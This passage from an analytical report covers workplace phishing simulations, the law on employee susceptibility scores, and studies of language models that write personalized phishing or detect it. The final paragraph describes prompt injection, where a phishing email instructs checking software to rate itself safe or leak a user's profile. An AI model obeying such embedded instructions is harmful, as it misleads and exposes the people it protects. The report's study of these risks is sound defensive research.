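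But the people who had clicked said they felt significantly more stressed than those who had reported the email, and less confident in their ability to deal with phishing. The size of the harm is uncertain. The researchers could not measure stress beforehand, although they did ask about stress on an average working day to check whether one group was always more stressed. The people who reported the email had also just seen a message congratulating them, which may have made them feel better than usual. A group that received no simulated email would have shown how much of the gap came from clickers feeling worse and how much from reporters feeling better. Only about one in twenty of those eligible answered, so people who were too busy or too annoyed may be missing.

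How an employer responds to a click also affects how people feel. In the CREST experiment described earlier, a brief training message worked without the anxiety that a compulsory course caused. GoDaddy instead waited two days, told people they had failed and sent them on a course. Losing a payment also made participants in the experiment anxious. Trouble with an employer is much more serious than losing a small sum in a laboratory, so the study may understate the effect of real penalties.

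There is less evidence on trust. Ryan Wright, a professor at the University of Virginia, told SHRM, an association for human resources professionals, that in a large field experiment, phishing tests could lead people to see cybersecurity as "an agent of harm" and to feel betrayed. This finding describes how people felt, but not how many later ignored a genuine message. Security practitioners do worry about that. In ITPro's *‘They risk damaging confidence’*, Simon McNally of the technology company Thales advises caution with lures about pay, bonuses, leave or personal hardship because they may make staff doubt real announcements on those subjects.

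Shame could also make people less willing to admit a mistake. The review *Cyber Security Behaviour In Organisations* (2020) reports that most employees who learned after an experiment that they had fallen for a fake email felt shocked, surprised or angry with themselves. It adds that reprimands might make staff afraid to report phishing. Again, this evidence is mostly about what might happen. Researchers have also suggested that resentful employees may click on purpose, as a protest. Schwab, Nussbaum and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes Phishing Simulation Campaigns (Un)Acceptable*, tested this with 793 people who read about a planned simulation. Neither the promise of money, nor the lack of consent, nor the threat of penalties significantly changed how likely participants thought they were to click deliberately.

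Organizations in the European Union have halted phishing simulations after a backlash over deceptive emails (Tolsdorf, Langer and Lo Iacono, 2025). In Newfoundland, the health authority promised to finish an investigation within two weeks. More than two months later, Fagan (2026) reported in *NLHS Still Reviewing Controversial Holiday Phishing Exercise* that it was still not ready to share the details, so its employees were still waiting to learn how the email had been approved.

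### What can replace consent to each test

Warning GoDaddy's staff on December 13 about the next day's fake bonus email would have made the test pointless, but employees can agree to receive occasional fake emails without knowing when they will come or what they will be about. In the experiment by Schwab and colleagues, participants found a simulation more acceptable if employees had consented beforehand, and less acceptable if a click could lead to an interview or dismissal. However, the participants were imagining a simulation at work and had not just learned that a promised bonus was fake.

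Asking for consent makes the results less accurate. Few people may volunteer, as happened in Carnegie Mellon's 2008 trial, and those who do may be more careful than everybody else. Even a general warning affects behavior. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues) cites an experiment by Baillon and colleagues in which people who had received no warning clicked more often. *Designing Ethical Phishing Experiments* (Jakobsson and Ratkiewicz) had already described ethics and accuracy as conflicting requirements. The loss of accuracy is a modest drawback for an employer, which needs only a rough idea of its risk, and a warning that makes people more careful achieves part of what the training is meant to do.

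In *Ethics and Phishing Experiments* (2018), David Resnik and Peter Finn accept that these experiments deceive people and break the usual rules of informed consent, but argue that researchers can still run them ethically. They say researchers should minimize the risks, protect privacy, let people opt out before the experiment begins, and debrief them afterwards by explaining what happened and why.

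Two large studies, the trial at UC San Diego Health and one by Czybik and colleagues, met these conditions only in part. Czybik and colleagues sent fake emails to about 7,700 employees of a German university, and an AI model wrote many of these emails using information about the recipient from the web.

| | UC San Diego Health | German university |
|---|---|---|
| Notice beforehand | Staff knew that simulations happened, but not when | Staff got a briefing a week before a two-week campaign |
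| Opt-out | None described | None |
| Debriefing | Only the training page, for those who clicked | A message to all participants a week after the last email |
| Use of results | No bearing on employment; researchers saw anonymized data | Researchers analyzed clicks anonymously and the university penalized nobody |
| Approval | Security, legal and research compliance teams | Data protection officers, administration and an elected personnel council |

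People in the control group at UC San Diego Health, who saw only an error page, may never have learned that they had clicked on a test. Telling them during the trial would have spoiled the comparison, but the medical center could have told everyone at the end.

Ho and colleagues argue that their analysis added almost no risk, since the medical center would have run simulations anyway and the researchers never learned who had clicked. This is a good defense of the research, but it does not justify the simulations themselves. Czybik and colleagues make a similar argument, but it covers only part of their study. The German university would have sent generic fake emails anyway, but nobody would have searched the web for each employee and built a profile from the results. The researchers limited the risk by keeping the data on their own secured servers, deleting it afterwards, and reading every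 email before it went out, removing four as inappropriate.

Czybik and colleagues also explain that nobody could withdraw because deleting one person's result would have required recording whose it was, which would have ended the anonymity that protected everyone from retaliation. This argument applies to withdrawal after the campaign but doesn't rule out an opt-out beforehand, because researchers can take a name off a mailing list without knowing whether that person would have clicked. The university prohibited opt-outs for security reasons, which is understandable for its routine training, since people can't opt out of real attacks. But employees who objected to the profiling could have received the generic email instead. The researchers call their design one possible compromise and warn against treating it as a template.

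### Can an employee refuse?

An employee who depends on her salary may agree to almost anything her employer asks. If her manager can see who declined, refusing may look like an admission that she expects to fail. A consent form signed on the first day of a job is no better, because she usually has to sign it to take the job. The law may or may not accept such consent, but it is morally weak unless she can refuse without penalty and without her manager ever finding out.

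Elected representatives can refuse more safely, because no single employee has to bear the consequences. They can also read the lure before it goes out, which the whole staff cannot do without spoiling the test. At Newfoundland's health authority, a union representative who had just spent months hearing about canceled leave would probably have objected immediately to a fake day off. In ITPro, one security consultant recommends a review by human resources, communications and senior leaders, but they might have missed the problem because they all work for management.

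Representatives can still approve a test that hurts a minority. A fake medical notice might not bother most staff, but it would be painful for someone waiting for a diagnosis. An employer could let people opt out of tests on a few sensitive subjects, such as illness or debt, without giving a reason. They would still receive the other tests.

At the German university, the personnel council approved compulsory training and gave up the right to withdraw. In return, it insisted that nobody be able to link a click to a name. An individual employee could hardly have won that condition by refusing to sign a form. The condition also left the university with no record from which to calculate a susceptibility score.

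## How European and American law treat employee susceptibility scores

Suppose a company with offices in Hamburg and San Diego sends every employee a simulated phishing email each month, and a vendor's software uses the results to score each person. Anyone who scores above 80 automatically loses access to the payment system. Managers also see the scores when they fill a post. The company could defend most of this in San Diego. In Hamburg, it would need the agreement of its works council, if it has one, before sending the first email. It would probably also break data protection law there as soon as a manager used a score to choose between candidates.

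### A legal basis for keeping the log

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information about an identifiable person. It still covers the log if staff numbers replace names, because the company can match each number to an employee. The company therefore needs one of six legal bases for keeping the log. Consent is the most obvious basis, but it is weak because it counts only if the person gives it freely. European data protection authorities think employees rarely can, since they may fear the consequences of refusing.

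The company would do better to rely on its legitimate interests. It would have to show that it needs the data to pursue such an interest, and that the employees' interests and rights don't outweigh that interest. Under the GDPR's preamble, network security counts as a legitimate interest, but only where the processing is "strictly necessary and proportionate".

The evidence on training therefore also matters legally. Since training has so little effect on clicking, a company can't simply assume that it needs a permanent record of who clicked. Click rates for each department might serve nearly as well. EU cybersecurity law requires some employers, such as large hospitals and power companies, to train their staff, but that requirement doesn't extend to scoring them.

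Whatever the legal basis, the company must tell employees what it collects, why, and how long it keeps it. The notice needn't spoil the tests, because it can leave out their dates and lures.

The company would almost certainly also have to carry out a data protection impact assessment, a written analysis done in advance of whether the processing is necessary, how it could harm people and how the company will limit that harm. The GDPR requires one when processing is likely to pose a high risk. EU regulators list nine signs of high risk and say that processing with two of them usually requires an assessment. Scoring employees has two, because it rates people and uses data on people who cannot easily object.

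*Handlungsempfehlungen* ("recommendations for action"), by Bieker, Mohammadi and colleagues (2018), is official guidance on how to run simulated attacks on staff lawfully. Some of them wrote for the data protection authority of the German state of Schleswig-Holstein. The guide grew out of a trial at a large hospital there, in which staff faced simulated attacks during their normal work, received training and were then tested again. The hospital first agreed the trial with its staff council, the public-sector equivalent of a works council, and described it in a document that employees could read. The guide includes a model agreement for other employers and treats an impact assessment as necessary. It also lists violations of employees' personality rights, which protect their privacy and dignity, among the things an employer could be liable for.

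### What a German works council can block

Under Germany's Works Constitution Act, the works council, a body that employees elect to represent them, must agree before an employer introduces a technical system for monitoring employees' behavior or performance. German courts apply this rule to any system capable of such monitoring, whatever the employer intends. The Hamburg office therefore couldn't avoid the requirement by promising to look only at averages. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation board with a neutral chair decides.

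The works council also has a say in the general criteria for assessing staff and the guidelines for selecting people for transfer or dismissal. It could accept the simulations but refuse to let managers see the scores. The personnel council at the German university described earlier made this kind of bargain.

But a works council can't approve what the GDPR forbids. In December 2024, in a case about personnel software at a German company, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that agreements with a works council must meet the GDPR's ordinary requirements and that courts can review them fully. Employees also have a works council only if they have elected one, and staff at many smaller companies haven't.

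### From the security office to the personnel file

Under the GDPR's principle of purpose limitation, an organization that collects personal data for one purpose may not use it for an incompatible one. Compatibility depends on how closely the new purpose relates to the original, what the people concerned would expect, and how the new use could affect them.

Cutting off an employee's access to the payment system serves the same purpose as the simulation, which is to protect the company from fraud. It may still be disproportionate, for instance if she needs the system for her job. Choosing whom to appoint is a different purpose with more serious consequences, and employees who were told about a security test wouldn't expect their results to be used that way.

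The company could try to avoid the problem by announcing from the start that it would use the scores for appointments. It would then have to justify that use, which would be hard because clicks predict later clicks poorly.

Employers are often tempted to reuse data they collected for another purpose. Gelman, Hastings and colleagues (2026) review several cases in *Workplace Surveillance and Insider Threat Risk Management*. Amazon's French warehouses gave workers handheld scanners to track goods, then used the scanner records to measure how fast each person worked. The French data protection authority fined the company €32 million in 2023. Barclays installed software that gave managers anonymous figures on time spent at desks, and later extended it to show figures for individuals. An employer whose phishing program reports only department averages could easily start reporting results by name.

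A German regulator fined the clothing retailer H&M €35.3 million over its records on employees. Managers in Nuremberg had kept notes on employees' health and family problems and used them in decisions about staff. The practice was discovered when the notes accidentally became visible on a network drive.

Gelman and colleagues sort such cases using a list of privacy harms by the legal scholar Daniel Solove. Several of his categories fit a susceptibility score:

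- **Identification** happens when the code in a link connects a click to a name.
- **Aggregation** happens when the software combines clicks, training records and leaked passwords into a portrait that none of them gives alone.
- **Secondary use** happens when a manager consults the score before making an appointment.
- **Exposure** happens when a dashboard shows colleagues who the riskiest employees are.

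Employees can suffer the first two harms even if nobody ever penalizes them.

The review surveys published work, so it doesn't show how often security data end up in personnel decisions, but it does identify one way this could happen. Security teams use the term "insider threat" both for people who steal data on purpose and for people who make honest mistakes, and they often watch for both with the same tools. An employee who clicks on a fake parcel notice may therefore come under a program designed to catch thieves. Gelman and colleagues recommend limiting the indicators in such programs to behavior at work and excluding personality traits. That would rule out a label such as "authority responsive", which PhiShield gave the assistant at NorthBridge.

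### When a score counts as a decision

The GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. Many employers assume that this rule doesn't concern them because a manager always makes the final choice. The leading case, the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), makes this assumption risky. (The CJEU is the Court of Justice of the European Union.)

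The case concerned SCHUFA, a German company that predicts whether people will repay loans. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving a negative report from SCHUFA. When she asked how the company had scored her, it described its method in general terms but refused, citing trade secrecy, to say which data it used or how it weighted them. It also argued that its customers made the decisions, not SCHUFA.

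The CJEU held that calculating the score can itself be an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The CJEU reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the borrower could not get an explanation of the score from either company. SCHUFA would not have to explain it because it had made no decision, and the bank could not explain it because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

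So if managers in Hamburg reject nearly everyone who scores above 80, the company can't rely on a human having signed each rejection. The automatic loss of access to the payment system is simpler because no human is involved. The dispute would be over whether the effect is significant. It probably is for a payments clerk who can no longer do her job, but probably not for someone who never used the system.

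The ruling may not fully apply to susceptibility scores. A phishing vendor usually processes data on the employer's behalf, so the employer remains responsible for explaining the score, which narrows the gap that worried the court. The ruling also depends on how much weight the score carried in practice, which Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal scholarship site, describes as a factual finding. A company whose managers often overrule the score would have a much better defense, so it should record how often they do.

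Where the rule applies, the decision is unlawful unless it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorizes it, or the person explicitly consents. An employer would struggle to show that an employment contract requires a phishing score, and consent has the weakness already described. Even under the contract and consent exceptions, the employee can demand human review, give her side and contest the decision.

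A German provision quoted in the judgment allows predictions of a person's behavior in decisions about contracts only if the data are demonstrably relevant and the predictions use a scientifically recognized statistical method. The German court doubted that the provision was compatible with the GDPR, and it may not cover phishing scores, but it is still a useful test of their quality. A formula like PhishingBox's would have trouble passing because it relies heavily on whether employees finish their courses on time, which is a weak predictor of how often they will click.

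### What an explanation has to contain

A person subject to an automated decision can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The CJEU explained what this means in February 2025, in a case involving the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated check rated them a poor credit risk.

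The court held that the company must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data. Handing over a complex formula is not enough. Explaining how different data would have changed the result may help. If the company believes a full answer would reveal a trade secret, it must show the information to the regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

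Such an explanation is easy to give for many susceptibility scores. The system administrator in PhishingBox's example could learn how far a perfect training record would have lowered his score. That would tell him more than the formula alone and might lead him to ask why training counts for so much. If a manager really made the decision, this right may not apply, but he could still request a copy of his personal data, which should include the score.

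### Is a phishing score a high-risk AI system?

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, adds rules that depend on what an AI system is for. The act defines an AI system as one that infers how to produce its outputs, and its preamble excludes software that only follows rules written by people. It therefore probably covers software that learns from employees' emails who is likely to obey a fraudster, but probably not a score calculated by a fixed formula with hand-picked weights.

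If the software is an AI system, it may be "high-risk" under the act. High-risk systems include those intended for decisions on promotion or dismissal and those intended to monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behavior. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give "employee risk profiling" as an example of evaluating behavior, which seems to describe a susceptibility score exactly. But the draft excludes systems that employers use "purely and exclusively" for safety or to protect property and company assets, and a security office would describe its susceptibility score that way.

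Most cases probably depend on the word "exclusively." A score would be high-risk if managers consulted it about appointments, but not if it only adjusted the employee's email filter. A tool that showed its warnings only to the employee could also fall outside the high-risk category, because the draft exempts systems that support workers in their tasks without reporting on them to anyone else in the organization. PhiShield closely resembles one of the Commission's high-risk examples, a law firm's system that allocates work using a score based partly on how quickly lawyers answer their email.

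Adding a human reviewer does not change the classification. The act exempts some systems that perform only narrow or preparatory tasks, but never those that profile people. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) specifically says that monitoring tools that use behavioral scoring cannot rely on this exemption.

Vendors could try to avoid the rules by describing their products as security tools, because classification depends on the vendor's intended purpose. Under the act, an employer that then used such a product to decide appointments could take on the vendor's legal duties. The guidelines are still a draft, and the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* notes that they have no formal timetable for adoption and will not be binding even when final.

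### What applies in December 2026

Most of the EU AI Act's rules on high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them for the uses the act lists, including employment. The postponement did not suspend the bans that already applied, as Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* notes.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 |
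|---|---|
| GDPR: legal basis, notice to employees, purpose limitation, limits on automated decisions | In force since May 2018 |
| AI Act: bans on inferring emotions at work and on exploiting vulnerabilities | In force since February 2, 2025 |
| AI Act: accuracy, risk management and human oversight of high-risk systems | Postponed to December 2, 2027 |
| AI Act: duty to tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system on them | Postponed to December 2, 2027 |

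The AI Act also gives people a right to an explanation when a high-risk system plays a part in a decision that significantly affects them. This could help an employee whose manager made the final choice. But the right depends on the system being classified as high-risk, so she can hardly use it before December 2027.

If a vendor puts a system on the market before that date, the high-risk rules cover it only once its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even without such a change.

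The same amendment makes it easier to test a score for bias. Testing may require data on employees' disabilities, which the GDPR generally forbids the employer to process. The AI Act already made an exception for vendors of high-risk systems. The amendment extends the exception to employers that use high-risk systems and to other AI systems, if the data are strictly necessary and the employer applies strict safeguards.

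### The bans on inferring emotions and exploiting vulnerabilities

Employers in the EU may not use AI to infer the emotions of people at work, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission's guidelines from February 2025 limit this ban to systems that use biometric data, such as facial expressions, voice or typing rhythm. A product that inferred stress from the way an employee types, on the theory that stressed people click on more phishing links, would therefore be illegal. The safety exception would not apply, because the Commission restricts it to protecting life and health, not preventing fraud. Software that only analyzes the words in an employee's emails falls outside the ban.

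The act also bans AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities, but only if three conditions are met. The vulnerability must be due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The system must have the purpose or effect of materially distorting the person's behavior, so the company behind it need not intend harm. And the distortion must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to someone.

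A susceptibility score alone does not meet these conditions, because calculating it doesn't distort anybody's behavior. The ban could matter more for the simulated emails. If an AI system used payroll records to find employees in debt and sent them fake offers of a salary advance, it would be exploiting their economic situation to make them click. But clicking a harmless link probably doesn't cause significant harm unless the employer dismisses people for it. A real scam built the same way could easily cause such harm.

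The list of vulnerabilities is narrower than the everyday meaning of the word. The Commission says temporary circumstances such as unemployment or heavy debt may count, but loneliness does not, because anyone can experience it. A tendency to obey authority is not on the list either, although fraudsters rely on it. A separate ban on harmful manipulative techniques, which does not require a particular kind of vulnerability, might cover some of these cases.

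### The same score in San Diego

The United States has no general federal law on workplace privacy. The federal wiretapping law allows a party to a communication to record it. An employer that sends a simulated phishing email is a party to the communication, so logging who clicks raises few problems under that law.

Some US states require employers to tell staff about electronic monitoring. Gelman and colleagues list New York, Connecticut and Delaware, and describe a law that Maine enacted in 2026. Maine employers must disclose the type and purpose of the monitoring and mention it to applicants during job interviews. These rules would let an employee find out that her clicks are recorded, but they leave her employer much freer than the GDPR does in how it uses those records.

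Discrimination law sets firmer limits. Federal statutes prohibit employment discrimination based on characteristics such as race, sex, disability and age (for people 40 and over). Employees can also challenge a neutral-looking practice that disadvantages a protected group, unless the employer has an adequate business justification. A score that penalized slow replies could disadvantage some disabled employees. To challenge it, an employee would usually need statistics that only the employer or its vendor has. In 2025 the federal government told its agencies to give such cases low priority, though employees can still bring their own lawsuits.

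New York City goes further by requiring employers to get an independent bias audit of any tool that plays a large part in hiring or promotion. The audit covers only sex, race and ethnicity, so it could miss a phishing score's effects on older or disabled staff.

California has some of the strongest state rules. An exemption for employee data in its consumer privacy law expired in January 2023, so Gelman and colleagues' statement that the law does not require employers to give employees notice is out of date. Employees of businesses large enough to fall under the law can now ask to see the personal information their employer holds on them. Since October 2025, state civil rights rules have made clear that discrimination law covers automated systems that help a human make an employment decision, and employers must keep the related records for four years.

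Further California rules take effect for existing systems on January 1, 2027. An employer that uses automated technology to decide on promotions, demotions or dismissals will have to notify employees beforehand and explain how the technology works if they ask. It will also have to let them opt out or, in many cases, offer them an appeal to a human instead. But these rules apply only if the technology replaces or substantially replaces human judgment. They would not apply to a San Diego manager who understands the score, considers other information and has the authority to disregard the score, even if he usually follows it. In Hamburg, the score itself could count as a decision if the manager usually follows it.

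Most American employees also work "at will", meaning their employer can dismiss them for almost any reason that isn't discriminatory or otherwise illegal. An employer can therefore generally adopt a rule of firing anyone who fails three simulations, even if those failures reveal little about the person. Unionized employees are better protected because their employer normally has to bargain with the union before introducing new grounds for discipline.

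## Language models that build personal profiles for phishing and for defense

Data protection law restrains employers, but it does not stop criminals from compiling a file on each employee. The work involved used to deter most of them, because spear phishing takes research and careful writing and was worth the effort only against valuable targets. A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can do the research and the writing in under a minute. An employer could also use a model to build the same kind of file to protect the person it describes.

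### From an email address to a tailored email

Czybik and colleagues tested automated spear phishing at the German university whose personnel council had insisted on anonymous results. They began with the email addresses of 7,741 employees and found public information online about 4,010 of them. For 3,310 of these people, small language models condensed the search results into a profile and wrote an email based on it, usually about an academic topic such as a conference or a research collaboration. An experienced phishing researcher did the same by hand for another 100, chosen at random, with five minutes to read about each person and two minutes to write. Everyone else received a generic email, either a fake password notice or a fake survey about communication at the university.

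The click rate was 3.9% for the generic emails, 10.0% for those a model had personalized and 24.2% for those the researcher had written. The model's emails cost about $0.03 each, or roughly $0.30 per click. The researcher spent almost 12 hours on 100 emails, or about half an hour per click. A criminal with a single target might have done better writing by hand, but only the automated method could reach thousands of people cheaply.

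Czybik and colleagues overstate the effect of personalization when they conclude that it almost tripled the click rate. Most of the generic emails went to people with no public information, who may differ from their colleagues in other ways. For example, some of their accounts may have been inactive. The study's detailed results allow a fairer comparison, limited to people with public information. The rates below are clicks per delivered email, so the overall rate for personalized emails is 10.4% rather than 10.0%.

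| Public information about the recipient | Generic email | Email personalized by a model |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 5.5% | 12.7% |
| A moderate amount | 6.6% | 12.1% |
| A lot | 5.5% | 6.3% |
| All three groups | 5.9% | 10.4% |

On this comparison, the personalized emails got about 1.8 times as many clicks. Even that figure doesn't isolate the effect of the personal details, because the personalized emails were also about different subjects, and click rates at UC San Diego Health ranged from 2% to 31% depending on the subject. The researchers could have separated the two effects by sending some employees an email that the model had written for a colleague.

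For the people with the most public information, personalization made almost no difference. Czybik and colleagues suggest that the models paraphrased long profiles more freely, so fewer specific details reached the email. But the difference they measured was small. The typical email reused 17% of the words in a long profile and 18% of those in a shorter one. Another possibility is that the people with the longest profiles are prominent academics who get conference invitations every week and delete them. Under either explanation, a few facts were enough to make an email convincing, so shortening a university's staff pages without removing them might not protect anyone.

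The hand-written emails suggest that automated ones could improve. The 24.2% comes from one expert and 99 delivered emails, so its margin of error is about 8 points either way, but it is still well above the models' result. The researchers deliberately used small models that an attacker could run privately. When they tried ChatGPT on a few people who had consented, the profiles were better.

### Heiding's attack and defense tests

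A smaller experiment produced much higher click rates. In *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (2026), Heiding, Lermen and colleagues randomly divided 101 volunteers, most of them recruited around universities, into four groups. Ordinary spam had a click rate of 12%. An email written by human experts had a rate of 54%, as did emails that a language model researched and wrote alone. When people could correct the model's work, the rate was 56%.

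With about 25 people in each group, a result of 54% means the true rate could be anywhere from about 35% to 71%. The experiment therefore shows that the model's emails worked much better than spam, but not that the model was as good as the experts. The experts' result also depended partly on a formatting error that changed how the link looked in 11 of their 24 emails. Of the people who got those emails, 72% clicked, compared with about 38% of the others.

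The volunteers were easier targets than the German employees. They had signed up to receive targeted marketing emails and had told the researchers where they worked or studied and in what field. Those details also helped the software find the right person, and 88% of its profiles were accurate and useful. The German employees had received a warning about phishing a week before their campaign began. Heiding and colleagues also used stronger models, so the difference between 54% and 10% has several possible causes.

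The same study tested language models as a defense. The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, 363 phishing emails and 18 legitimate ones. It flagged 97.25% of the phishing emails and none of the legitimate ones. It caught every phishing email that a model or an expert had tailored to a recipient, and 81% of the ordinary ones taken from existing collections.

Eighteen legitimate emails are too few to show that false positives are rare. A detector that wrongly flags 15% of genuine messages would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 18, yet it would give an employee who gets 40 genuine emails a day about six false alarms daily. Accuracy also depended heavily on the model. GPT-4o, a leading OpenAI model at the time, caught only 15% of the AI-written emails that the volunteers had received and wrongly flagged two of the legitimate ones.

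Claude made these judgments from the sender's address, the subject line and the text. It had no profile of the recipient, although the attacker had used one to write many of the emails. Defenders may therefore not need a file on each employee, even if attackers have one.

### Facts that make a story plausible

Personal information can make a phishing email more effective in two ways. Facts about the target's work can make the story plausible. A billing clerk, for example, is more likely to believe an email about a late invoice if it names the supplier she dealt with last week. With a psychological profile, an attacker can also exploit her character, for instance by posing as an executive because she rarely questions authority.

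*Engineered Persuasion* provides evidence that personal details make emails more convincing. In the study, 180 American workers judged emails that they knew were simulated. The least personalized emails mentioned only the worker's employer. The most personalized also gave the worker's name, job title and responsibilities, and mentioned a coworker and a project the two shared. With each of the three steps up in personalization, the average rating for convincingness rose by 2.40 points out of 100, and the odds that workers said they would open the link rose by 28%, roughly doubling over all three steps.

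Details that were wrong or vague made people more suspicious. But when a message contained more detail, people who would not have clicked were less likely to report it and more likely to delete it. The study measured only what people said they would do, but if they behave this way at work, personalized phishing could deprive IT departments of early warnings.

### Does matching a message to the person persuade?

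The evidence on psychological matching is weaker. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (2024), Matz, Teeny and colleagues had a language model write pairs of iPhone ads, such as one for outgoing people and one for reserved people. Extraverted participants tended to rate the ad for outgoing people more effective. Ads matched to openness and conscientiousness also worked, but ads matched to agreeableness did not. The effects were smaller in a repeat with 471 people. Telling participants that an AI had tailored the ads to personality types made no significant difference, so disclosure may do little to protect people.

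Each of these ads was tested against one written for the opposite personality rather than a good ad aimed at everyone, so the matched ad may have been no better than an ordinary one, and the mismatched ad may simply have put people off. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) compared tailored messages with generic ones. GPT-4 wrote short political messages, some tailored to the reader's age, party and other attributes. Messages tailored to the right attributes moved opinions by 4.83 percentage points, those tailored to the wrong ones by 3.12, and generic messages by 6.20. The difference between correctly tailored and generic messages was not statistically significant overall, but the generic message did significantly better on two of the four issues.

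Donation appeals show a similar pattern. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), appeals tailored to the wrong person raised less than generic ones, and correctly tailored appeals beat generic ones in only one of two studies.

Results also depend on what researchers measure. Participants in the iPhone study judged which ad seemed more effective. In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, people rated real political ads from Facebook, and how well an ad matched their openness to new experience helped predict their ratings. But someone can rate an ad highly without changing their mind, so *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) treats perceived persuasiveness and attitude change as separate outcomes.

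The best evidence that personalization changes opinions comes from debates. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate a social or political question with another person or with GPT-4. Some opponents received six facts about the participant: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had these facts, the odds that participants ended up agreeing more with their opponent were 81.2% higher than when the opponent was a person without them. When GPT-4 lacked the facts, the odds were 21.9% higher, which was not statistically significant. Comparing GPT-4 with and without the facts isolates the effect of personalization. That difference had a p-value of 0.04, just below the usual threshold, so the evidence for an effect is modest. The same facts gave human debaters no measurable advantage.

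*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), a much larger study, found a much smaller effect. In it, 76,977 British adults discussed politics with one of 19 models. Some models received the participant's initial opinion and the reasons for it, which should be more useful in an argument than age or gender. Others were trained on conversations that included such personal data. Personalization increased persuasion by an average of 0.43 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method of personalization added more than 1 point. Telling the model to supply facts and evidence added 2.29 points compared with only telling it to be persuasive. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found no clear advantage for tailored political messages.

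The study by Hackenburg and colleagues should be given more weight than the debate experiment with 900 participants because it is larger. Personalizing a political argument probably helps, but only slightly. Researchers still disagree about how far to generalize. Teeny and Matz maintain that individualized messages generally do better than generic ones, according to Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Mastering the Art of Persuasion*. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts agree that their result does not show that personalization is ineffective, and expect that other models or methods may do better.

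These political studies provide little reassurance about phishing, because deciding whether you agree with an argument is different from deciding whether an email is genuine. To a clerk reading an email about an invoice, the right supplier's name looks like evidence that it is genuine. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) draws a related distinction between setting a message in the user's circumstances and matching its content to the user. To defend its staff, an employer would probably learn more from asking which requests look normal in each job than from giving everyone a personality test.

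### A defense profile for professors

*An LLM Agent-Based Framework for Whaling Countermeasures* (Miyamoto, Iimura and Michishita, 2026) proposes a defense built largely on facts about a person's work. Whaling is phishing aimed at senior people, such as those who can approve payments or open confidential files. The framework is meant for professors at Japanese universities, who often control research money and whose grants, co-authors and committee posts are public.

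A language model first gathers this public information into a vulnerability profile. The profile lists the professor's positions and authority, the people she works with, her communication habits and her busy times of year. Another model then derives risk scenarios from the profile. One might be a fake message from the research funding office at the end of the financial year, when grant reports are due and she has little time to check.

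The next step turns these scenarios into a defense profile, which lists what she should watch for and how she can verify a request. The profile also draws on internal information, such as who must approve a payment and which systems she can access. When an email arrives, a model compares it with the profile, rates it as safe, suspicious or dangerous, and explains why. It might tell her to confirm a request by phone or to visit the funding office's website without using the email's link. It does not block the email, so the decision remains hers. Unlike the Phishing Funnel Model, this system does not predict whether she would be fooled.

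The preliminary test involved a few sample emails and two professors, one of whom was an author of the paper. The system flagged fake messages about problems with grant paperwork. It gave a low to moderate risk rating to an email that resembled one professor's normal correspondence and had a newspaper article attached. Miyamoto and colleagues report no accuracy rate and did not run the same model without the profiles to see whether the profiles made a difference.

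The missing comparison matters because Claude caught every tailored email in Heiding's test without using a profile. A profile may be more useful for recognizing legitimate messages. An urgent request to approve a budget looks suspicious unless the software knows that this professor approves budgets every March. A good test would therefore need many genuine emails, especially unusual ones, as well as phishing.

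### What a stolen profile would reveal

Heiding and colleagues point out that attackers and defenders can use the same vulnerability profiles. A leaked profile does the most harm when it contains information an attacker could not have found independently.

| Information in the profile | Could an outsider find it? | Use to an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Job title, grants, co-authors | Often, at a university | Makes a story plausible |
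| Busy periods and reply habits | Partly | Suggests when to write |
| Approval chains and access rights | Rarely | Shows whom to impersonate and what to request |
| Past clicks in phishing simulations | No | Shows whom to try first |

An attacker can rebuild the public part of a profile for a few cents, so its theft changes little. The internal part that Miyamoto and colleagues add is much more valuable. A thief who knows that payments above a certain amount need a second signature can request slightly less to avoid that check.

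An attacker can send 4,000 personalized emails for about $120, but the more people receive an email, the sooner someone is likely to report it. An attacker who wants to stay unnoticed has to choose a few targets, and a click history helps in choosing them. In the model fitted earlier to the UC San Diego Health figures, a random employee had about a 12% chance of clicking on the next email, and someone who had clicked on four out of eight had a 27% chance. To have a better than even chance of at least one click, an attacker would need to write to six random employees, but to only three of those repeat clickers.

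Profiles can leak without a break-in, as H&M's notes on its employees did. Software that checks email creates another risk, because a phishing email can contain instructions for the software, such as to rate the message as safe. Miyamoto and colleagues acknowledge the general problem of manipulating the checker in this way. If the software can also send messages, such an instruction might get it to send out the profile.

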